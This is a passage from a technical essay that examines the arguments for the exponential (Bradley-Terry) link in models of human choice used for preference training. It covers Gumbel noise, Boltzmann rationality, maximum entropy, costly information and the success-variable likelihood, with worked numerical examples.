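Thurstone pointed out that someone in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both of the samples she is comparing. Let M be the effect of mood, so that the total for option i is r_i + X_i + M. Because M is the same in every total, it never changes which is largest. M can therefore have any distribution without changing the choice probabilities, so many different distributions of the combined noise X_i + M produce the same probabilities. Yellott concludes that choices cannot identify the distribution of the noise terms if those terms may depend on one another.

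When the noise is correlated, β no longer depends only on the scale of the noise. De Palma and Kilani describe a model due to David Strauss in which each option's noise is Gumbel but the noise terms are positively correlated. A number α, which is at least 1, sets the degree of correlation. Luce's formula still holds. If each noise term has a scale of 1, then β = α, whereas independent noise would give β = 1. When α is 2, the correlation is 0.75 and A's probability in the example rises from 0.665 to 0.867, although the standard deviation of each noise term is still 1.28. This happens because the shared part of the noise cancels, just as the mood does. A high β may therefore mean that the person's impressions are steady, or that they fluctuate a lot but together.

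### Asking for the worst option

Gumbel noise is asymmetric, which affects how people choose the worst option. A person who names the option with the smallest total r_i + X_i is picking the largest −r_i − X_i, so the noise in her choice is mirror-image Gumbel. In the example, she names C as the worst of the three with probability 0.702, whereas applying the exponential link to the negated rewards would give 0.665.

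The conflict does not depend on a particular noise distribution. De Palma and Kilani assume only that the person has a strict ranking of the options, which may vary randomly, and that she uses it to choose both the best and the worst option. They prove that her best and worst choices can both satisfy Luce's axiom only if she is equally likely to pick any of the options.

A similar problem arises for rankings. Suppose a labeller ranks A, B and C by repeated choice under the exponential link. If she starts with the best, she produces the order B, A, C with probability 0.216. If she starts with the worst and applies the link to negated rewards, the probability is 0.179. In a computer search for three options, Yellott found that the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.05, which he thought practically impossible to detect. But with 3,000 rankings in each direction, the difference of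 0.037 in this example would be detectable, since it is more than three standard errors.

The conflict disappears if a request for the worst option reverses the rewards but not the noise, so that the person picks the option with the largest −r_i + X_i. Yellott mentions this possibility in his 1977 paper. The assumption is odd if the noise represents a momentary impression of quality, because a favourable impression would then make an option more likely to be named worst as well as best.

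### The largest of many impressions

The theorems so far show what follows from Gumbel noise, but not why we should expect it in people. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) explains a common justification from the statistics of extremes: under suitable conditions, the Gumbel distribution is the limiting distribution of the largest of many independent draws, just as the normal distribution is for their average.

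To apply this to a human judge, we need a maximum that she takes within each option before comparing the options. For example, a reader might form many separate impressions of an essay and value it by the best one, such as her impression of its finest sentence. The noise in her valuation would then be close to Gumbel, provided that the individual impressions have a suitable distribution (the Gumbel is one of three possible limits for a maximum). If she averages her impressions instead, the noise is closer to normal. If she judges by the worst mistake, she takes a minimum, which gives the mirror image of the Gumbel. Labellers who check answers for factual errors seem closer to judging by the worst mistake. The limit theorem therefore supports Gumbel noise only for judges who go by their best impression, and we can't tell from choices between pairs whether a labeller goes by the best sentence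 or the worst mistake.

If readers judge an essay by its best impression, the number of impressions also matters. The largest of k independent standard Gumbel draws also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log k. An essay that makes twice as many impressions as another of equal quality therefore gains log 2, or 0.69, and is chosen two times in three. The reward fitted to these readers' choices would include a bonus for length.

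McFadden's account of the noise gives even less reason to expect a maximum. In his account, the noise combines all the tastes and attributes that the analyst has left out. If these are numerous, small and independent, and they add up, their total will be close to normal. A maximum does arise when an option is a category. For example, a commuter who chooses between bus and car may first pick the best route for each. Choosing between two specific answers to a prompt involves no such earlier choice.

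Researchers often give more practical reasons, which are not evidence about the people making the choices. *Gibbs Sampling with People* notes that Gumbel noise approximates normal noise and is mathematically convenient, and the two kinds of noise do lead to very similar curves for pairs of options. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) observes that normal noise gives no comparable formula for larger sets of options. McFadden also lists computational advantages among the attractions of the exponential link. In 1976, the model he thought most promising, which had normal noise and shared tastes, was impractical to fit for more than four options.

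### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott offers a reason that concerns choice itself. Suppose a person can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If she is instead offered k identical servings of each and still takes just one, it seems reasonable that her probability of choosing coffee should not change. Yellott calls this invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set. It follows from Luce's axiom, since multiplying the total strength of each kind of drink by k leaves the shares unchanged, but it does not by itself imply the axiom.

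Combined with a random utility model, it does. Let F(x) be the probability that a noise term is at most x, and suppose that every cup has its own independent noise. The person takes coffee if the best cup of coffee beats the best cup of tea and the best glass of milk. The largest of the k noise terms for coffee is at most x with probability F(x)^k, because all k terms have to be. The expanded choice is therefore the original choice with noise distribution F^k in place of F. Yellott shows that the two agree for all rewards and all values of k only if

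F(x)^k = F(x + b_k)

for some number b_k that depends on k but not on x. In other words, taking the best of k cups may shift the noise but must not change its shape or spread. Gumbel distributions are the only solutions. For the standard one, F(x)^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = F(x − log k), so every kind of drink gains log k and the comparison between them stays the same.

Other kinds of noise make the person more or less likely to take the drink with the highest reward as the number of cups of each drink grows. Suppose the only drinks are coffee and tea, and coffee's reward is one unit higher. With mirror-image Gumbel noise, she takes coffee with probability 0.731 when there is one cup of each, and 0.814 when there are two. If the noise has a fixed upper limit, then with enough cups the noise on the best cup of each drink will be close to that limit, so she will almost always take the drink with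 the highest reward.

The proof assumes that noise is independent across cups the person can't tell apart, which is hard to defend. If she likes coffee more than usual this morning, she likes every cup of it more. The k cups of coffee then have the same total, as do the k cups of tea and the k glasses of milk. She takes coffee when its total is the largest, and the probability of this does not depend on k. This is true for any noise distribution, so invariance gives no reason to prefer the Gumbel.

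Independent noise makes more sense if it arises afresh each time she inspects a cup, as errors might when someone judges the loudness of a series of identical tones. This defence relies on Thurstone's account, in which the noise is inside the chooser. In McFadden's account, the noise represents tastes and attributes that the analyst can't see, and these are the same for identical cups. Independent noise would also imply that merely adding cups of coffee draws people away from tea.

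A compromise would give each cup two noise terms, one shared by all cups of the same drink and one of its own. If the cups' own terms are independent standard Gumbel variables, the best of k cups still gains log k for every drink, and invariance holds whatever the distribution of the shared terms. But if the shared terms are normally distributed, for example, the combined noise for a cup is not Gumbel, and choices among one coffee, one tea and one milk violate Luce's axiom.

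## Boltzmann-rational choosers

The third argument for the exponential link starts from the fact that people make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational chooser tries to pick the option with the highest reward but sometimes fails for lack of effort or information. The parameter β measures how reliably she succeeds. The model takes its name from statistical physics.

The fact that people don't always choose the best option doesn't explain why their mistakes should follow an exponential formula. Researchers have derived the formula from three quite different assumptions: that an analyst knows only the person's average reward, that departing from a habit lowers her utility, or that acquiring information about the options lowers it.

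### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution p over options is

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i.

It is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from another distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. This is because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, so −D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(q_i/p_i) ≤ Σ (q_i − p_i) = 0.

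An appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* uses entropy to derive the exponential link. It begins with Herbert Simon's proposal that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The appendix formalizes this by assuming that the person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε.

Many distributions satisfy this condition. If ε is 0.425 in the running example, the average reward is 2.575. The person could achieve this average by picking A with probability 0.575, B with probability 0.425 and C never. She could also follow the exponential link at β = 1, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To choose between such distributions, the paper applies the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know, because any other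 would encode information you don't have. The first distribution has an entropy of 0.68 and the second 0.83, so the principle favours the exponential link.

The exponential link in fact has higher entropy than every other distribution with the same average reward. Let M be that average, and let q be the exponential link with the value of β that produces it. There is exactly one such value, because the average reward rises steadily with β. If Z = Σ exp(βr_j), then log q_i = βr_i − log Z. For any distribution p with average reward M,

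Σ p_i log q_i = βM − log Z.

The right-hand side is the same for every such p, including q itself, for which the left-hand side is −H(q). Therefore

D(p‖q) = −H(p) − Σ p_i log q_i = H(q) − H(p).

Since the divergence is never negative, H(q) is at least as large as H(p), and the two are equal only if p is q.

In this argument, entropy measures the analyst's ignorance and describes nothing in the person's mind. The analyst uses the maximum entropy principle to guess the person's choices from the average reward alone, but the person may choose differently. Suppose someone takes the first option she finds with a reward of at least 2, which makes her a satisficer in Simon's sense. If she is equally likely to find A or B first, she picks each half the time, never picks C, and gets an average reward of 2.5. But the maximum entropy distribution with that average gives C a probability of 0.116. The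 appendix's conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent is true only if satisficing means reaching a certain reward on average.

### A fixed shortfall gives the wrong curve

When there are only two options, the average reward determines the choice probabilities by itself. If the rewards differ by Δ, the person loses Δ whenever she picks the worse option, so ε is Δ times the probability that she does so. Hence

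P(better option) = 1 − ε/Δ.

When two answers have different rewards, only one distribution over them gives a specified expected reward, so the principle of maximum entropy adds nothing. This is the most important case for preference training, since labellers mostly compare two answers at a time.

If ε is the same for every pair, the curve isn't logistic. The last column gives the β an analyst would infer from each pair when ε = 0.1.

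| Gap in reward | P(better option) | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.47 |

The assumption gives absurd results for smaller gaps in reward. At a gap of 0.2 the person picks each option half the time, and at a gap of 0.1 she always picks the worse one, because otherwise her average loss would be less than the assumed 0.1.

With a constant β, the exponential link therefore holds only if the shortfall ε varies from pair to pair. With β = 1, ε has to be 0.189 at a gap of 0.5, rise to about 0.278 at a gap of 1.28, and fall to 0.238 at a gap of 2. This pattern follows from the exponential link, and satisficing gives no independent reason to expect it, though it is plausible because small mistakes lose little reward and people rarely make large ones.

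A fixed shortfall also conflicts with Luce's choice axiom. When A, B and C are available and ε = 0.425, the odds of choosing A over B are 2.72. If C is removed and ε stays the same, the person chooses A with probability 0.575, and the odds drop to 1.35. The theorem in the appendix allows for this because it fixes β separately for each choice set, so it doesn't imply that a person has the same β in every choice.

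Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to whole trajectories in 2008. Tan and colleagues describe the constraints in this approach as coming from observed behaviour. Suppose a driver's trips average 12 kilometres of motorway and 3 kilometres of side street. The highest-entropy distribution over routes with these averages makes each route's probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its motorway and side-street kilometres. The proof is the same as above, with two averages instead of one. Because the analyst then calls this weighted sum the driver's reward, the exponential link holds by construction, much as it does when researchers define reward as the logarithm of strength.

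### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, attribute the randomness to the chooser herself. Her default distribution p0 describes what she would do without thinking, and departing from it takes effort.

They measure effort by how much it takes to narrow down a set of possibilities. They assume that this effort depends only on the probability of the possibilities that remain, that reaching a less probable outcome takes more effort, and that the effort of successive steps adds up. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one then takes the same effort as halving the set three times. If f(p) is the effort needed to reach an outcome with probability p, additivity requires f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and the only functions that satisfy this and fall as p rises are −(1/β) log p for some positive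 β. They illustrate the formula with a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to confine the molecule to a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature is proportional to −log p.

Averaged over the options, the cost of moving from p0 to p is D(p‖p0)/β. The person therefore chooses p to maximise

Σ p_i r_i − (1/β) D(p‖p0).

If q_i = p0_i exp(βr_i)/Z, where Z now stands for the sum of p0_j exp(βr_j), then substituting r_i = (log(q_i/p0_i) + log Z)/β turns this objective into (log Z − D(p‖q))/β. The best choice is p = q, so she picks option i with probability proportional to

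p0_i exp(βr_i).

This is the optimisation problem used to train language models, with the person's default in place of the reference policy. Here, though, the objective is a hypothesis about how people behave.

If the default is uniform, the divergence equals log n − H(p), and the formula becomes the exponential link. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes the divergence as the generalisation of entropy for when prior information is available. A non-uniform default can change which option she picks most often, as the reference policy did in the earlier example.

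This derivation has an advantage over Luce's because it gives reward a meaning apart from the choice probabilities. The chooser weighs the average of r against a cost, so r is utility in the economist's sense, the quantity whose expected value she tries to raise. Luce's theorem requires a separate assumption to connect that quantity to the exponent.

However, an analyst who can choose the default freely can fit any positive probabilities in a single choice set. Ortega and Braun add that a change in the choice set may alter the default and β. They present this as an improvement on models that obey Luce's axiom, whose implications many researchers have criticised. This flexibility avoids the criticism, but unless something restricts how the default and β change, the model no longer predicts how removing C affects the odds of A against B. One would have to measure the default separately, for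 example from choices that people make with almost no time to think.

### Why this cost?

The exponential form comes from the logarithm in the cost. Suppose that in a pair the cost of picking the better option with probability p is 2(p − ½)² instead. The person maximises pΔ − 2(p − ½)², which gives

p = ½ + Δ/4

until Δ reaches 2, after which she picks the better option every time. This curve is a straight line with its ends clipped, and Kaufmann and colleagues list a version of it beside the logistic function as one of the two most common links in theoretical work. Near Δ = 0 it has the same slope as the exponential link with β = 1. At a gap of 1 it gives 0.75, against 0.731 for the exponential link, and at a gap of 2 it gives certainty against 0.881.

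We can also derive a cost from almost any choice curve. If C(p) is the cost, the person chooses p so that the slope of C at p equals the gap Δ. To obtain Thurstone's normal curve, for example, we set the slope at each p to the gap at which his curve yields that p. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) study a general class of such models, in which people maximise expected reward minus a cost that depends on the choice probabilities. So the idea that accuracy takes effort supports a curve that rises with the gap, but that idea alone doesn't favour the logistic curve.

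The case for the logistic curve therefore depends on Ortega and Braun's assumptions about cost. Additivity seems reasonable for a search that proceeds in steps. The assumption that cost depends only on probability is harder to accept. It implies that ruling out one of two equally likely answers takes the same effort whether the rejected one is a blank page or an essay with one subtle error in the final paragraph. For human readers, effort presumably depends on what they have to read.

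The derivation also requires each unit of effort to offset a constant amount of reward, which is easy to confuse with requiring a constant amount of effort. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Ortega and Braun's chooser as initially indifferent, with an amount of energy characterised by β for investigating her options. But suppose p0 were uniform and her effort, D(p‖p0), could be at most 0.111 for every pair. She would reach that limit on every pair and pick the better option with probability 0.731, whether the gap was 0.01 or 100. Her choices follow a logistic curve with a fixed β only if she can be as accurate as she wants, with each unit of effort offsetting the same amount of reward, and puts in more effort when more is at stake.

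### Random search instead of optimisation

Ortega and Braun raise an obvious objection to all models of this kind, including their own. A person who lacks the resources to find the best option can hardly solve the harder problem of finding the option that is best once the effort of searching is counted. They reply that the chooser doesn't solve this problem. She searches at random until her resources run out, and only an observer describes the results with a formula.

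In one example, a person draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and remembers the highest number. After m draws, she stops and chooses that number. As m grows, the difference between her choice probabilities and an exponential formula with β = m provably shrinks exponentially fast. But when m is large, both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option, so we can infer little from this agreement about how often she makes mistakes when m is small.

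For small m the two can differ considerably. If the urn contains two balls and she draws three times, she ends up with the higher number with probability 0.875, whatever the numbers are. Under the exponential link, this probability would depend on the gap between them. When the numbers vary continuously, the formula holds exactly with m − 1 as the inverse temperature, but it uses log F(v) in the exponent, where F(v) is the share of balls with a number no higher than v. Random search therefore supports an exponential in the logarithm of an option's rank rather than in its reward.

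Psychologists' models of evidence accumulation provide a better mechanism for choices between two options. The chooser gathers noisy evidence about the options step by step and decides once the evidence favours one of them by a fixed threshold. Ortega and Braun point out that the resulting choice probabilities match their formula, with the threshold as β. A higher threshold makes the chooser slower and more accurate. But the curve is logistic in reward only if the average evidence per step is proportional to the difference in reward, which is the difference premise from Luce's argument.

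### Rational inattention

Ortega and Braun take the default as given. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), derive it from the chooser's beliefs. Their chooser doesn't know what the options are worth. She starts with prior beliefs about the rewards and decides what information to gather, as a firm decides how long to interview each candidate and what to ask. She then updates her beliefs and picks the option with the highest expected reward. Gathering information lowers her payoff by λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of her beliefs.

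She never pays for information that won't affect her choice. If two findings would both lead her to pick A, she saves money by not telling them apart. Each option therefore corresponds to one finding, and it is enough to ask how often she picks each option for given true rewards. Let w_i be the probability that she picks option i, averaged over everything she thinks might be true. The cost of her information turns out to be λ times the divergence of her actual choice probabilities from w, again averaged over her prior beliefs. For any particular set of rewards, this is Ortega and Braun's problem with w as the default and β = 1/λ, so that

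P(i from S) = w_i exp(r_i/λ) / Σ w_j exp(r_j/λ).

The chooser also sets the weights w_j to maximise the average, over her prior beliefs, of λ log Σ w_j exp(r_j/λ).

If her prior beliefs don't distinguish between the options, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the exponential link. Nothing else about her beliefs then affects the probabilities. Matějka and McKay regard this case as a plausible benchmark for someone who knows nothing specific about the options beforehand.

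Suppose a labeller compares answer B, which she knows is worth 2, with answer X, which she hasn't read. X is worth either 3 or 1, and λ = 1. Her choices depend heavily on how likely she thinks X is to be worth 3.

| Prior chance that X is worth 3 | Weight on X | P(picks X) if it is worth 3 | P(picks X) if it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.40 | 0.284 | 0.518 | 0.127 |
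| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the odds are even, her choices follow the exponential link. When the prior chance is 0.40, she picks a better answer barely more than half the time, and a reward model fitted with the unweighted formula would estimate the gap between X and B as 0.07 instead of 1. When the chance is 0.25, reading X isn't worth the effort, so she always takes B.

In general, a score fitted without the weights contains λ log w_i as well as the reward. The extra term does no harm if the two answers are shown in random order and the labeller can't tell them apart before reading. But she can see at a glance when one answer is longer or better formatted. If she expects such answers to be better, she will read with that expectation, and the reward model's score will include it as part of the answer's quality.

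### Weights and the choice axiom

The best weights depend on which options are available, so Luce's axiom can fail. It would still hold if the weights stayed the same when options were added or removed, with w_i exp(r_i/λ) as the strength of option i. Suppose the labeller thinks there is a 25% chance that X is worth 3, so she always picks B over X. Now add an answer Z, which is worth −3 if X is worth 3, and 7 if X is worth 1. (X and Z might rely on opposite claims about the same fact.) Checking the fact wasn't worthwhile when she only had X and B to choose from, but adding Z makes it worthwhile. If the check then suggests that X is worth 3, she has reason to pick X. With λ = 1, she now picks X with probability 0.993 when it is worth 3, and she never picks B.

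Adding Z has therefore raised the probability of picking X from zero to nearly one. Matějka and McKay prove that such reversals can occur and note that no random utility model allows them. A weaker form of the axiom still holds, in which the options stay the same and only their rewards vary. If the reward of a third option changes while those of A and B stay the same, the odds of A against B don't change. Provided that the person picks each of at least three options some of the time, this condition and a similar one on options with equal rewards are together equivalent to the weighted formula.

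Matějka and McKay state that their results "depend crucially" on measuring information by entropy. They defend the measure by imagining that a person learns through a series of yes-or-no questions, since the expected reduction in entropy is then proportional to the expected number of questions. This assumes that she can ask any question and that every question takes the same effort. A labeller would then need as much effort to answer "Is this answer longer than a page?" as "Is the proof in this answer correct?"

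*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exponential link depends on this measure of information cost. For a given prior, other measures can make a rationally inattentive person's choices match any random utility model with additive noise. Costly information alone is therefore compatible with normal noise, Gumbel noise or any other additive noise.

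### The model as a default

People can also defend Boltzmann rationality for its simplicity, without claiming that any of these stories is literally true. Cundy and Filan call it one of the simplest variations on the assumption that people are completely rational, and mention that it has been used to explain bets and attention to advertisements. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* claims that it represents a satisficing person "without implicitly adding in any other assumptions" about her choices. On this view, a researcher who knows only that people tend to prefer better options should use a model with a single parameter for the strength of that tendency, and add complications when the data require them.

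A model of human choice should allow for mistakes, because otherwise it has to treat every slip as a true preference. Kaufmann and colleagues report a theoretical result that, in inverse reinforcement learning, the assumption of perfect optimality isn't robust to any error in the model of the human, while the Boltzmann model is robust to a fairly wide range of errors.

The argument gives weaker grounds for choosing the exponential link over others. The clipped straight line and Thurstone's normal curve also have a single parameter each and make better options more likely to be chosen. Maximum entropy could in principle favor the exponential link, but it plays no role in choices between two options, and with more options it requires the analyst to know the average shortfall in advance.

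A low β also can't represent every reason for a mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them, such as a viewer who tries several genres before she finds that she likes thrillers. In one of their models, she chooses by the exponential link, using her current estimate of each reward. They stress that Boltzmann rationality captures an inability to optimise but does not itself model learning or exploration, so they must also assume that her estimates approach the true rewards.

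Cundy and Filan give the example of a person who wants to cross a city and chooses between walking and taking a taxi, because both have worked before. It never occurs to her to borrow a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An algorithm that assumes she chose noisily among all the options may conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan keep the exponential link but apply it to a choice among familiar plans as well as single actions. This change made the algorithm considerably better at predicting players' goals in tests on records of a game in which people navigate between Wikipedia pages.

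## The optimality-variable likelihood

The fourth argument comes from engineering. Programmers have good general-purpose methods for Bayesian inference, which works backwards from an observation to its probable causes. To use these methods for choosing actions, they invent the observation that the action was optimal, and infer which action probably led to it. They set the probability of this observation proportional to the exponential of the action's reward.

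*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) traces the general approach to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1997 used the expectation-maximisation algorithm to raise the probability of a good outcome directly. The exponential version is best known from Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

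### Conditioning on success

Let O be a variable that equals 1 if an output is optimal and 0 if it is not. The construction sets

P(O = 1 | i) = exp((r_i − c)/η),

where η is a temperature and c is at least as large as every reward, so that the probability never exceeds 1. Levine writes simply exp(r) and assumes negative rewards. He points out that this costs nothing when rewards have an upper limit, because one can subtract the maximum from all of them.

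In the running example, with c = 3 and η = 1, the probabilities of O = 1 for A, B and C are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. If the reference policy produces option i with probability π_ref(i), Bayes' rule gives

P(i | O = 1) = π_ref(i) exp(r_i/η) / Σ π_ref(j) exp(r_j/η).

The constant c cancels. With a uniform reference policy, the result is the exponential link with β = 1/η. With any reference policy, it is also the policy that maximises reward minus a Kullback-Leibler penalty, with η in place of λ. One could sample from this policy by drawing outputs from the reference policy, drawing O for each, and discarding those with O = 0.

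"Optimal" can't have its usual meaning here. When the rewards are known to be 3, 2 and 1, only A is optimal, so the probability that B is optimal is zero, not 0.368. "Success" is a less misleading name for O = 1. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) defines optimality literally, as the event that the unknown best policy would take this action. Under this definition, exp(r) is only an approximation, and the paper concludes that the resulting posterior is invalid and can be arbitrarily poor. Agents that use this posterior can do badly in simple tasks that require persistent exploration. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that these agents' total losses can grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

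The success probabilities also mean very little. Raising c from 3 to 5 lowers A's probability of success from 1 to 0.135 but doesn't change the posterior. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) sets c to the largest reward, but notes that the maximum is generally unknown when long-run values replace immediate rewards.

### Where the exponential comes from

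Levine grants that the formula for the probability of success "might at first seem like a peculiar and arbitrary choice", and defends it by the natural posterior it leads to. But Bayes' rule works equally well with other functions. It makes each option's probability its share of the total strength, where strength is the reference probability times the probability of success. If the probability of success were r/3, a uniform reference policy would lead to the linear rule. The exponential therefore has to be assumed. Levine also observes that one can delete O from the model and attach the factor exp(r) directly to each action without changing any result.

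The exponential is better justified when a task has several steps. Levine gives each step its own success variable and conditions on success at every step. The probabilities multiply, and since exp(r_1) × exp(r_2) = exp(r_1 + r_2), the posterior depends only on the total reward, provided that the environment involves no chance. Among continuous functions, only an exponential has this property, by the same functional equation that appeared in the argument from Luce's axiom. If the probability of success were logistic, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), two steps with rewards of −1 each would both succeed with probability 0.072, but two steps with rewards of 0 and −2 would both succeed with probability 0.060, although the totals are equal. This argument doesn't justify the exponential for a labeller who compares two finished answers, because each answer has only a single reward.

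A further difficulty arises when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example, B for certain and a coin toss between A and C have the same average reward, but the chance of success is 0.368 for B and 0.568 for the coin toss. Conditioning on success therefore selects the coin toss with probability 0.607. Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking. He explains that conditioning on success makes both good actions and lucky outcomes more probable, so the inference treats the agent as if it had some influence over the environment.

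He fixes this by holding the environment's probabilities constant and looking for the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy. That policy gives each action a probability of one half. He shows that this is a recognised form of approximate inference, but it is also the optimisation problem that Ortega and Braun's chooser solves when its default is uniform. Exact conditioning on success averages strength over uncertain outcomes, so averaging reward instead requires giving up exact conditioning and relying on the optimisation problem.

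### Learning from approvals and rejections

Abdolmaleki and colleagues apply the success variable to preference training in a method called PMPO. An answer now counts as a success if people prefer it, and the aim is a policy with a high probability of success. Each round of training first reweights the reference policy by the probability of success, as above, and then fits a neural network to the reweighted distribution. That network can serve as the reference policy for another round.

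The paper says that the success probability "is a design choice and depends on the information available". If the developers have a score f for each answer, they can set the probability proportional to exp(f/η). If people have marked individual answers as good or bad, the developers use those marks directly, without an exponential.

The best argument for the success variable is that it allows learning from more kinds of feedback. The Bradley-Terry model requires two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Much feedback doesn't have that form, as when a user clicks thumbs-down on a single answer or a program fails its tests. PMPO can learn from ratings of single answers, even if all of them are approvals or all are rejections.

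To see how rejections can be enough, suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, and people approve of the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Conditioning on approval gives the first answer a probability of 0.9/1.5, or 0.60. The rejection probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, and subtracting each from 1 recovers the approval probabilities, which give the same 0.60.

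In training, this means lowering the log-probability of rejected answers while penalising movement away from the reference policy. Without the penalty, training could lower a rejected answer's log-probability indefinitely. In the example, the exact posterior requires a penalty coefficient of 4, which is 1 divided by the overall rejection rate of 0.25. Abdolmaleki and colleagues simplify this by using one tuned coefficient for all prompts, normally 2 when they learn from rejections alone. A coefficient of 2 would give the first answer in the example a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.60, so how sharply the policy favours it depends partly on the tuning.

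Their clearest result for negative feedback comes from a robot arm that stacks objects. They trained a value function on 140,000 recorded episodes and used it to mark the steps in the first 40,000 as better or worse than expected. Imitating all the episodes gave an average reward of 24. Adding the better steps as positive examples raised it only to 26, adding the worse steps as negative examples raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. They say they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong.

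They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the top two counted as successes. Training on successes and failures together was faster than training on either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. However, the experiment can't be evidence for the exponential link, because the reward model had been fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which already assumes that link.

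The benefits of unpaired feedback come from having a success variable at all, and the version of PMPO that learns from marks has these benefits without assuming anything about how success depends on reward. Marks also make success observable, which exposes a weakness of the exponential. Unlike a logistic curve, it puts a ceiling on reward. If η is 1 and half of all people approve of an answer, no other answer can have a reward more than 0.69 higher, because at that point the exponential already predicts that everybody approves.

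### From a policy to a chooser

The discussion so far concerns a policy, meaning how often a model should produce each output. The same formula would be a strange description of someone trying to succeed. A person who knows that two options succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 should take the first every time, and succeed 90% of the time. Someone who chose according to the posterior would take it 60% of the time and succeed 78% of the time. If we repeat PMPO's training round exactly, using each result as the next reference policy, the probability of the first option rises from 0.60 to 0.69 to 0.77 and eventually approaches 1, so the policy is random only because the procedure stops early.

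To predict a labeller's choice, we need a further assumption about how she uses success to choose. Several assumptions are possible, and they lead to different predictions. Suppose again that the two options pass her test with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and that all results are independent, including those from repeated tests of the same option.

| Rule | Probability of choosing the first option | Odds |
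|---|---|---|
| Draw an option at random, keep it if it passes, otherwise start again | 0.600 | 1.5 |
| Test both, repeating until exactly one passes, and choose that one | 0.857 | 6 |
| Test both once, and toss a coin unless exactly one passes | 0.650 | 1.86 |

Under the exactly-one rule, the first option alone passes with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the second alone with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the odds favor the first option 6 to 1.

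In general, if the options pass with probabilities p_i and p_j, the draw-and-keep rule gives odds of p_i/p_j. It reproduces the Bradley-Terry model exactly when p is proportional to exp(βr), as the standard construction assumes. Under the exactly-one rule, the odds are

[p_i/(1 − p_i)] / [p_j/(1 − p_j)].

For this to equal exp(β(r_i − r_j)) for every pair, p/(1 − p) has to be a constant times exp(βr). Solving for p gives

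p = 1/(1 + exp(−βr − a))

for some number a. So the exactly-one rule yields the Bradley-Terry model if and only if the probability of success is logistic in reward. For example, with β = 1 and a = −2, A, B and C pass with probabilities 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269. A alone passes 2.72 times as often as B alone, and the labeller picks A with probability 0.731. The result extends to larger sets, where the probability that option i is the only one to pass is proportional to p_i/(1 − p_i).

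If we keep the exponential but use the exactly-one rule, the constant c no longer cancels, so it affects the predictions. With c = 3, A always succeeds, so it beats B every time. With c = 4, A beats B with probability 0.788 and B beats C with probability 0.749, though both gaps in reward are 1. Both probabilities approach 0.731 as c grows and success becomes rare for every option.

Which rule is more realistic depends on the task. Draw-and-keep suits a shopper who inspects one item at a time and takes the first acceptable one. A labeller who reads two answers side by side is closer to the exactly-one rule. But that rule requires her verdict on each answer to vary from one reading to the next. If she approves of both answers and her opinion is settled, rereading them will never break the tie.

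### Success and failure have to add up to one

Levine can ignore the probability of failure, because he only ever conditions on success. The exactly-one rule and learning from rejections both need it, and here the exponential form runs into trouble. For answers with scores, Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose that the probability of success is proportional to exp(f/η) and the probability of failure to exp(−f/η'). They also rely on success and failure adding up to one. If the constants of proportionality, call them k and m, are the same for every answer to a prompt, this requires

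k exp(f/η) + m exp(−f/η') = 1

for every score f that occurs. The left-hand side is a U-shaped (strictly convex) function of f, so it can equal 1 for at most two values of f.

If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1 and both temperatures are 1, we can choose the constants so that A succeeds with probability 0.881 and fails with probability 0.119, while C has the reverse probabilities. But then B's probabilities of success and failure are both 0.324, so they sum to 0.648 instead of 1.

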